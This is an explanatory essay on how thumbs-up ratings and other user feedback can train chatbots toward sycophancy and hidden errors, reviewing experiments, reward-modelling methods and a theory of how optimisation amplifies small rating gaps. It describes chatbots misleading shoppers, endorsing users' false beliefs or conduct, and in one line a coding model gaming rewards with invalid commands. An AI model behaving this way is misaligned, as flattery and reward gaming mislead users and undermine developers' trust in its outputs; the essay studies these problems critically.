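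| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before shoppers knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost the same. An A/B test that collected ratings at the end of the chat would have shown almost no difference, although most of one chatbot's customers ended up wanting their money back. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, shoppers' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

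The damage also extended beyond shopping. On a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise hallucinated answers, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate judgements, but was 58% after training with hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) ran a wider range of tests on Liang and colleagues' models and found a growing indifference to truth after RLHF. Because it reused the same small models, it is better evidence of the kind of damage than of how common it is. It is still unknown whether much stronger models would behave this way under the same training.

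As a remedy, hindsight suits errors that later events expose. Liang and colleagues prove that when a judge sees N steps of the consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step and γ, a number below 1, discounts later steps. The bound shrinks as N grows, so waiting longer helps. But it assumes that the judge can recognise the consequences as good or bad. Suppose that the tenant's landlord pays on day 28, within the thirty days her letter allowed. She would happily give the letter a thumbs-up in hindsight, because nothing that happened to her revealed that he owed the money two weeks earlier. In the shop, a product table settles whether the television has 8K. To simulate a useful outcome for the tenant, the developer would need a simulator that knows the law where she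 lives.

### Can a large number of users make up for what one misses?

A popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users, including some housing lawyers, so if a tenant doesn't notice that it gave the wrong deadline, another user may catch the error. Users evidently do report some hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes a test on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, in which the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also find that complaints can point to errors that automated judges miss.

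How much the crowd helps depends on what the developer does with its reports. If a share s of users can see model B's hidden errors, B's apparent error rate is 4% + 12% × s, which stays below model A's 10% until s reaches one half. Ratings would therefore still favour B, the worse model, if 40% of users could see every hidden error, because the users who miss those errors would outnumber those who notice them.

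Suppose that 10,000 tenants receive the same wrong deadline and 2% of them know the law. Those 200 people notice the error, and if 4% of them rate the answer, the developer gets 8 thumbs-down. The other 9,800 are content, and if 1% of them rate it, the developer gets 98 thumbs-up. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn that about 92% of raters like the answer. But if one of the eight critics also wrote down the correct deadline, someone who read and checked the comment could fix the error for everybody. Having many users therefore helps much more when the developer investigates individual complaints than when it only counts them as votes.

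Neither approach works when s is zero. If no user can see an error, having more users won't get it reported. When users all lack the same knowledge, as patients tend to with medicine, they miss the same errors.

In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) collected data on 6,233 medical chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT and published in OpenAI's store, and asked 1,500 of them a clinical question five times each. An AI judge, whose scores human reviewers largely confirmed, gave about a quarter of those tested 0.8 or lower out of 1 for factual quality. Yet of the 573 chatbots in the full collection that had any ratings, 536 averaged four stars or more. Among the thousand most used, neither positive nor negative reviews correlated noticeably with the quality scores (correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.08).

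This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers seem to have correlated the number of reviews with quality, since positive and negative reviews both rose almost in step with usage. A popular chatbot collects more complaints even if it is accurate, so the share of negative reviews would have been a better test. One clinical question is also too little to measure a chatbot's accuracy well. Still, four-star averages did not guarantee good medical answers, and more than 90% of the chatbots had no ratings.

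Developers can look for hidden errors without waiting for users to find them. OpenAI tested the same new model on a separate set of high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor. Han and colleagues at Meta recommend separate factuality checks alongside their heart model, which mainly captures positive tone.

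## Do users rate agreement above accuracy?

The tenant had no opinion about the legal deadline, so she didn't notice that the chatbot had got it wrong. But people often already have an opinion when they ask a question. Suppose she painted the living room black and asks the chatbot to confirm that her landlord can't deduct the cost of repainting. If the law allows the deduction, an accurate answer will disappoint her, and she may give it a thumbs-down because she thinks it is wrong.

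Suppose she also writes that the dispute is keeping her awake. A reply can offer emotional support and still tell her that the deduction is legal, but agreeing that it is illegal would be a factual error. Endorsing her conduct, for example by telling her that she treated the landlord fairly, is harder to assess, because no statute determines whether she did and the chatbot has heard only her side. Researchers have used the word sycophancy for both false agreement and undeserved endorsement, but the evidence that people reward them is not equally strong.

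### What annotators preferred

The best-known early evidence from annotators is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted the formula that reward models use, but replaced the difference between the two answers' scores with a weighted sum of the features, α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃. Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level, and each α is that feature's weight. On new pairs, the fitted model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained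 on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred. Its effect was modest, since no single feature raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to more than about 56%. Truthfulness also helped. But if matching beliefs and being truthful each added six points, the two effects would cancel when an answer endorsing a user's false belief competed with an otherwise equal correction, and each would have a predicted 50% chance of winning. Annotators can therefore value truth and still provide no net incentive for it when it conflicts with agreement.

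Sharma and colleagues tested conflicts between agreement and accuracy using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive endorsement of the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me," which makes the result weaker evidence of a preference for agreement over accuracy. The reward model usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time.

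Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately difficult, because the crowdworkers could not look anything up and each response endorsing a misconception was the best of 4,096 drafts. But it was also too easy in one way, because they were judging somebody else's misconception. A user who already holds the belief has more reason to find the endorsement convincing.

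### When the user is right

A preference for agreeable answers may be harmless, since an answer that agrees with a user who is right is also accurate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) therefore assessed the user's claim as well as the answer. An AI grader rated how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time.

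The team, based at Meta, compared three datasets. The first was the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used. The second was votes from Chatbot Arena, which come closest to deployment feedback because the voters are members of the public using the site. The third was Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

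| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, users' preference for validating answers is weak, and in most Chatbot Arena comparisons the two answers were equally validating. On factual matters, Arena users favoured validation more when the claim was correct than when the evidence was divided, as we'd expect from people who care about accuracy. On moral and interpersonal matters they did the opposite. Their strongest preference in the table is for answers that validated claims the grader considered invalid.

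The paid annotators showed little or none of that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task affects the judgement, since an Arena voter may pick the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may weigh the values at stake. A user clicking a thumb is probably more like the Arena voter. The Arena result still calls for some caution, because the two answers usually come from different models and differ in many ways besides agreement, and calling a moral claim invalid is itself a judgement. Even deserved agreement can cause trouble in training, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general.

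A sycophantic assistant is not in itself evidence that its users rewarded sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The training then made it more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work they said they liked. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of several drafts from an earlier Claude model, some forms of sycophancy declined.

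AI judges can also add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and some of the criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model on criteria that either emphasised one of twenty such values or favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The difference is small, especially as the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

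### Advice about people's own conflicts

Annotators and Arena voters mostly have little at stake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice on personal disputes, where people care a good deal about who was right. They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, much as a chatbot user usually rates a single answer.

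Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In the experiments that compared chatbots directly, endorsement raised trust by 6–9% and willingness to return by 13%. It had a larger effect on people's belief that they were "in the right", which was 25% higher after the live chats and 43% and 62% higher in the imagined disputes. After the live chats, those who had received endorsement were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

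The participants frequently described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they don't seem to have knowingly chosen flattery over truth. If that is how users see it, they miss unwarranted endorsement the way they miss a subtle error.

The experiments are limited because they compared endorsement only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been right in the original conflict, so some participants may have deserved the endorsement and rated it highly for that reason. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if we accept the forum's verdict.

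*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Five hundred people had short conversations with all three, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective. So at least some people distinguish comfort from objectivity and still choose the more comfortable chatbot.

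More flattery doesn't always earn a better rating, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary model with an objective version and two versions made more sycophantic. On average, participants rated the ordinary model highest for satisfaction (4.41 out of 5) and trust (4.26), while the objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73. But the ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic. If these results carry over to live products, making such a model more objective would lower its ratings, and making it more flattering might not raise them. Participants exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the others, so conversation length would not have revealed their lower opinion of it.

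### Thumbs on real conversations

The evidence closest to deployment feedback comes from *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic-led study of Claude conversations, which used two separate samples. To find out how common such conversations are, the researchers took 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To see how users reacted, they used 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded conversations from none to severe on three kinds of potential harm:

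- Reality distortion, where Claude might leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- Value judgement distortion, where the user lets Claude decide what is right or who is a good person.
- Action distortion, where Claude takes over a personal decision, for instance by scripting messages to a partner that the user sends unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations, usually because Claude validated what the user already believed and seldom because it invented something.

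In the rated sample, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. The researchers compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations that had moderate or severe potential for harm, and of those with signs that the harm had happened.

| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up rate, potential for harm | Thumbs-up rate, signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
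| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Users who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted gave poor ratings, while users who had adopted a false belief, and presumably didn't know it was false, remained satisfied. This resembles the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which people liked a misleading chatbot until they learned what they had bought.

The definitions explain part of the contrast. The researchers often identified harm to values or actions by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. They identified adopted false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from pleased users. The right-hand column is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how harm changes ratings. The left-hand column doesn't have this problem, because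 its labels did not depend on whether the user expressed regret or satisfaction.

The higher thumbs-up rates are only a correlation. Users chose whether to rate, a language model supplied the labels, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask Claude to judge their marriage may give praise more readily than people who ask for help with broken code, although the researchers found the same pattern within every subject area.

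Timing may also inflate the difference. The comparison pooled all fourteen months, during which both the thumbs-up rate and the share of potentially harmful conversations rose, so those conversations come disproportionately from months when users rated everything more favourably. If all of them dated from June 2025 or later, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate at about 83%, three points above the baseline.

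The researchers also checked whether subjects became more popular in the months when conversations about them had more potential for harm. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These results add little evidence, because any two quantities that rise over the same fourteen months will correlate. The researchers point out that users could dislike potentially harmful conversations in every subject and still produce a positive correlation in the subjects where they disliked them least.

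### Does the preference reach the reward model?

If users reward these conversations, a reward model trained on human preferences might do the same. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to validate a dubious belief, pass judgement or take over a decision. They drew 32 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. Stronger selection changed the share of disempowering answers little. The reward model lacked the clear preference for such answers that the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably steer away from them either.

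A high score for a "disempowering" answer isn't always a mistake, as one of their examples shows. A tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer recommends eating, taking a short break and then working for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but leaves the decision to the user. The grader counted the first as disempowering, and the reward model scored it 0.84 and the second −0.14. Many hungry people would also prefer the first answer, and neither answer contains anything false. Of the three categories, only reality distortion bears directly on whether users rate agreement above accuracy.

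Developers can reduce sycophancy even if some users reward it. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared.

### Is it the agreement or the tone?

A more charitable reading is that people want encouragement, often for good reasons, and dislike being corrected coldly. In an invented example, users approve of 90% of warm replies and 70% of cold ones, whether or not the reply agrees with them. If three quarters of agreeing replies are warm but only a quarter of corrections are, users will approve of 85% of the agreeing replies and 75% of the corrections. A reward model could learn from those ratings to avoid corrections, even though no user objected to being corrected. In that case, the right remedy would be to make corrections warmer.

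Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation for interpersonal advice. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they varied tone and endorsement separately, so that some participants read warm criticism and others read endorsement in a neutral, machine-like style. Endorsement raised the quality ratings, but warmth had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that people rate responses more highly for telling them they were right, even after accounting for tone, at least when the advice is about their own conduct. It doesn't show that they would rate a correction about tenancy law the same way.

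Many users also complain about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in 9.46% of them, including worries that it validates harmful thoughts. One user wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." Others valued the same behaviour as emotional support, and some compared it to established techniques in psychotherapy. People who post about a chatbot's manner are not a random sample, so the percentage is weak evidence about users in general. But some users clearly dislike flattery, and a developer who looks only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may miss this.

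Users may dislike fawning more than the uncritical agreement that makes answers less accurate. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. Participants who found a chatbot more fawning trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). If users give higher ratings to chatbots they trust more, training on those ratings could remove the fawning but leave the uncritical agreement. The model would then seem less sycophantic to its users but still tell the tenant that her landlord can't charge her for the black paint.

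The evidence that users prefer agreement to accuracy is fairly weak for plain facts, where people mostly choose the truth when someone explains it well. It is stronger for judgements about users' own conduct, which they can't easily check. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't record the reason for the rating. A tenant who gives a thumbs-down to an accurate reply about repainting may not believe it, or she may believe it and wish that the chatbot had first acknowledged how worried she was.

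## How does training turn a lopsided signal into changed behaviour?

Before users' clicks can train a model, a developer has to convert them into numbers and choose a number for answers nobody rated. Optimisation can then amplify a preference that shifts users' ratings by only a few points until it determines most of the model's answers.

### What number does silence get?

Suppose the chatbot could send the tenant a plain letter, the same letter followed by a warm goodbye, or a furious letter, and that 10,000 users receive each version.

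| | Plain letter | Warm goodbye | Furious letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Thumbs-down | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| No rating | 9,975 | 9,920 | 9,800 |
| Score if silence counts as a negative | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Score if the developer discards silence | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Average reward if silence earns zero | +0.0015 | +0.0040 | 0 |

The same clicks produce a different winner under each scoring rule. If silence counts as a negative, the score is the share of all answers that got a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down then lowers the score no more than silence does, so the furious letter wins because it got the most thumbs-up, even though it got just as many thumbs-down. If the developer discards unrated answers, the score is the share of thumbs-up among the rest, and the plain letter wins, but on only 25 ratings. If a thumbs-up counts as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as zero,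 the warm goodbye wins because its thumbs-up outnumber its thumbs-down by the widest margin.

Han and colleagues counted silence as a negative when they trained their heart model. Most such labels are probably wrong, since crowdworkers approved of more than 80% of the silent messages on the BlenderBot site. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the same problem in other fields, such as medical records, where a missing diagnosis doesn't mean the patient is healthy. Wrong labels don't necessarily spoil the ranking of answers, though. If users praise the same fraction of good answers of every kind, sorting answers by their chance of praise also sorts them by quality. The order stays the same even if users are more likely to praise answers that are more clearly good. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018)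 mentions this bias along with another, in which some positive examples are easier to obtain. Hearts on cheerful farewells fit the second bias, and these farewells can outscore better answers.

Giving silence a reward of zero can still favour answers that attract more clicks, because training maximises the average reward over all the answers the model writes, and more clicks mean more chances to earn a point. This is true even in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, where each answer changes the model in proportion to its reward and an answer with zero reward changes nothing. (Many algorithms subtract the average reward first, which makes answers that got no feedback slightly more or less likely.) The outcome also depends on the penalty for a thumbs-down. If it were −0.1 instead of −1, the furious letter would score higher than the warm goodbye, with 90 points against 58.

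*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) used rewards of 1 for positive feedback, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. In the experiment, people described abstract shapes and a small model tried to select the right ones. An untrained copy of the model then judged from each person's next messages whether they were pleased with the last move. The researchers compared three ways of learning from these judgements. One imitated positive moves and rejected both neutral and negative ones, another gave neutral moves zero reward, and the third discarded neutral moves.

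Imitating only the positive moves worked best. The best version, which sorted feedback into positive and negative, raised the model's success rate from 31% to 82% over six rounds of play and retraining. Chen and colleagues found that adding a neutral category made the data slightly cleaner, but that having more data with a little noise was better. Each way of handling neutral feedback was paired with its own learning algorithm, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Neutral feedback also differs from silence. The researchers left out the last move of every game because no message followed it, and a chatbot's unrated answers often have no message after them either.

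A developer can also guess the missing ratings. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise satisfaction, then uses it to label every reply that users left unrated. Xu and colleagues used a similar method to get their large improvement on BlenderBot. But the classifier learns from people who gave feedback, so it extends their habits to everyone else's conversations.

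### Making rare praise less rare

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so nine out of ten training batches of 100 randomly drawn messages would contain none. Han and colleagues therefore assembled a million examples, 10% of which had hearts.

This changes the scores in a predictable way. If the developer samples hearted messages uniformly and silent messages uniformly, every answer's log-odds of a heart rise by the same constant:

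log(0.10/0.90) − log(0.001/0.999) ≈ −2.2 + 6.9 = 4.7.

That multiplies the odds by 111. An answer with a real 0.45% chance of a heart now scores 33%, and a cheerful farewell with a 0.6% chance scores 40%, so the farewell still ranks higher. A developer can recover the real rates by subtracting the constant, one of two corrections that *Rare Events* credits to King and Zeng, who studied wars between countries, which are also rare.

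The constant is the same for every answer only if the sampling is uniform. If the developer kept silent coding answers at twice the rate of other silent answers, coding answers would lose log 2, or about 0.7, relative to the rest. Rebalancing also widens the gap in predicted probability between the farewell and the other answer from 0.15 percentage points to 7, so a developer who uses that probability as the reward will push the policy harder towards farewells. Using the log-odds avoids this, because the gap stays at 0.29.

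Rebalancing doesn't change which answers users chose to praise. Training on more hearted messages taught Han and colleagues' classifier more about what attracts hearts. It scored a random hearted message above a random unhearted one 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

### Training on thumbs without pairs

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single ratings instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons and kept one answer from each pair at random, labelled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. The annotators had judged every pair, so the result shows that a developer can manage without pairs when no ratings are missing. With thumbs, some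 ratings are missing because users don't rate every answer.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy on the ratings themselves. The best-known way is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. Its name comes from two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily. For an answer y to a prompt x, the method defines an implied reward

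r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the current policy and π_ref the starting one. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, r is log 10, or about 2.3. The reference point z₀ is the policy's average drift from its starting point. The value of the answer is then

λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the user liked it,

λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the user disliked it,

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) is the S-shaped curve that reward models also use. Training minimises the average of λ − value, taking λ_D or λ_U to match the rating. It therefore makes liked answers more likely and disliked answers less likely. A larger β makes the curve steeper, so the value levels off sooner and the policy usually drifts less. If the policy raises the probability of a liked answer by some crude change that shifts all its answers, z₀ rises as well and cancels the gain.

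The separate weights λ_D and λ_U are there partly for unequal counts. With n_D liked and n_U disliked answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 3/2.

With ten dislikes for every like, a developer would set λ_U, the weight on disliked answers, to 1 and λ_D, the weight on liked answers, between 10 and 15. The researchers found this range by experiment and suggest weighting dislikes more heavily where avoiding bad answers matters most, as with toxic language. In a test, they discarded 90% of the liked answers in a dataset and set λ_D to 13.33. A Llama model trained this way still beat one trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of answers.

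However, they chose the discarded answers at random, which isn't how users withhold praise. The advice also relies on counts that may mislead. For example, the assistant whose answers were 80% good received 8 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down. Because those counts are equal, the rule permits equal weights, and training proceeds as if good and bad answers were equally common. Multiplying every thumbs-up by the same weight also can't correct for users who give them more readily to farewells than to clarifying questions.

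KTO can also give too little weight to complaints from the few users who notice a subtle error. When an answer's implied reward is extreme, the S-curve is nearly flat and the example has almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the policy from mislabelled examples but may also keep it from learning from examples that are hard and important. Suppose thumbs-up ratings from many contented tenants have already made the model much more likely to give a wrong deadline. A housing lawyer's thumbs-down on that answer would then have little effect, just as a mislabelled example would.

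Likes and dislikes may also come from different prompts. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so that its likes come mostly from writing prompts and its dislikes from coding prompts. They prove that training a classifier on single ratings also limits the loss DPO would have on pairs, provided that both kinds of rating come from the same mix of prompts. To restore that mix, they multiply each dislike by

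P(thumbs-up | prompt) / P(thumbs-down | prompt),

which a small classifier estimates from the prompt. If 80% of ratings on a writing prompt are likes, a dislike there counts four times. If 20% of ratings on a coding prompt are likes, a dislike there counts a quarter. In tests with two small models and thumbs made from an existing dataset's scores, their method did better than KTO. But it gives complaints the least weight in the subjects where the model does worst, which a developer might not want.

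### Rewarding accepted suggestions

The code-completion model Cursor Tab learns from rewards that its developers set by hand. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

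0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only if p is above 25%. In general, with a reward of a for acceptance and −b for rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b). Swapping a and b would raise the threshold to 75%, and the model would interrupt far less often. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

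The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The gain came almost entirely from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

Silence is much less of a problem for Tab than for a chatbot, because Tab's developers can observe whether the programmer accepts each suggestion it shows. When the model shows nothing, though, they can't learn whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If training makes the model too cautious about some kind of code, there will therefore be little data to reveal the mistake. Showing nothing also lets the model avoid negative rewards, as Composer did by issuing invalid commands, though Tab's developers intended this and Composer's did not. Acceptance also doesn't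 show that a suggestion is correct, since a programmer can accept one that contains a bug.

The method needs feedback on suggestions from the current version of the model, because the calculation assumes that the model being trained wrote them. Jackson and colleagues take 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

### How a small gap becomes a large change

Once answers have scores, a theory from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, predicts what optimisation does with them. They study the training objective that balances reward against distance from the starting policy. If training finds the exact optimum, then

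new probability = old probability × e^(t × reward) / Z.

The tilt strength t is 1/β, where β is the penalty on distance, so a weaker penalty means a stronger tilt. Z is the average of e^(t × reward) under the old policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose tenants write that a landlord can't charge for repainting a black living room, when he can. The starting policy endorses this false premise 30% of the time and corrects it 70%. The reward model gives endorsements 1.0 and corrections 0.5. With a tilt strength of 2, endorsements get a weight of 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and corrections get 0.7 × e¹ ≈ 1.90. The new policy therefore endorses the premise 2.22 / 4.12, or about 54%, of the time.

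| Tilt strength | Share of answers that endorse the false premise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

Under the usual reward-model formula, a lead of 0.5 means that annotators prefer the endorsement in 62% of comparisons. They prefer the correction in the other 38%, yet a strongly trained policy almost never gives it. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the highest preference for any single feature was 56%. If nothing else distinguished the answers, even that preference would raise endorsement from 30% to 41% at strength 2 and to 83% at strength 10.

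The general result covers any behaviour g that an observer can score. For endorsement, g is 1 if the answer endorses the false premise and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(t × reward)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers and is positive if answers with more of the behaviour tend to have higher weights. When g is only ever 0 or 1, this becomes

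change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the starting rate of the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. In the example, 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12 ≈ 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

Under the formula, training leaves the behaviour unchanged if the average weights are equal, and makes it rarer if corrections have the higher average weight. Training also changes nothing if the starting policy always endorses the premise or never does, because p(1 − p) is then zero. A policy that is accurate about the law and rarely endorses the premise is fairly safe when the tilt is small. If it starts at 1%, a tilt of 2 raises it to 2.7%, but a tilt of 10 raises it to 60%.

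### Mild and strong pressure can point in opposite directions

When t is small, e^(t × reward) is close to 1 + t × reward, and the formula simplifies to

change ≈ t × p(1 − p) × (average reward of endorsements − average reward of corrections).

A developer who plans only light training can therefore compare two averages. If endorsements score higher on average, training will produce more of them.

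Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the result. In an example with our own numbers, every endorsement scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, an exceptionally clear one, scores 3, so corrections average 0.3. At a tilt of 0.5, endorsement rises from 30% to 34%, as expected from the averages. At a tilt of 2, it falls to 7%, because the policy has learned to write the exceptional corrections. The reverse can also happen if a few endorsements are charming enough to outscore everything else. A developer who tests a reward under light training may therefore wrongly predict the direction of change in the full run.

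### Selection, imitation and repeated rounds

The theory also covers best-of-N selection, in which the model drafts N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Only an answer's rank matters here, so a small but consistent lead has the same effect as a large one. If every endorsement of the tenant's premise narrowly outscored every correction, the chatbot would give a correction only when all its drafts were corrections. Endorsement would rise from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with four drafts, and to over 99% with sixteen. Real scores overlap, which makes the effect smaller. The constant that rebalancing adds to the log-odds doesn't change the ranking, so the same draft wins.

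Imitating praised answers tilts the policy too. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 1% of endorsements and 0.5% of corrections, and the developer trains the model to copy the answers with a thumbs-up. If the model copies them faithfully, each round doubles the odds of endorsement. The endorsement rate goes from 30% to 46% after one round and 77% after three, even though 99% of endorsements got no praise. Rounds of reinforcement learning add up in the same way if the penalty is based on distance from the latest release instead of the original policy. Five rounds at a tilt of 2 then have the same effect as one round at 10.

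### Where the gap comes from

Optimisation can amplify a reward gap but doesn't create one. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons between an endorsement and a correction. For each pair, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the endorsement, then average over pairs. If the reward model can reproduce the annotators' preferences exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If it can't, the average still has the same sign as the gap, as long as the annotators' bias is large compared with the model's errors.

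Endorsements can win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward than corrections, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that nine endorsements in ten are plausible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 2% of the time. Annotators then choose endorsements in 54% of all comparisons, but the mean reward of endorsements is slightly below that of corrections. Light training would therefore make the policy endorse the false premise a little less often.

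The theory deals with comparisons, but the same reasoning applies to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a classifier learns only from rated answers, a difference in response rates creates a reward gap just as a difference in approval does. If tenants approve of endorsements and corrections equally often, but a satisfied tenant is twice as likely to click after an endorsement, endorsements lead by log 2, or about 0.69, in log-odds. If the developer uses the log-odds as the reward, a tilt of 2 raises endorsement from 30% to 63%. This increase comes entirely from the difference in click rates, without any tenant preferring to be told something false.

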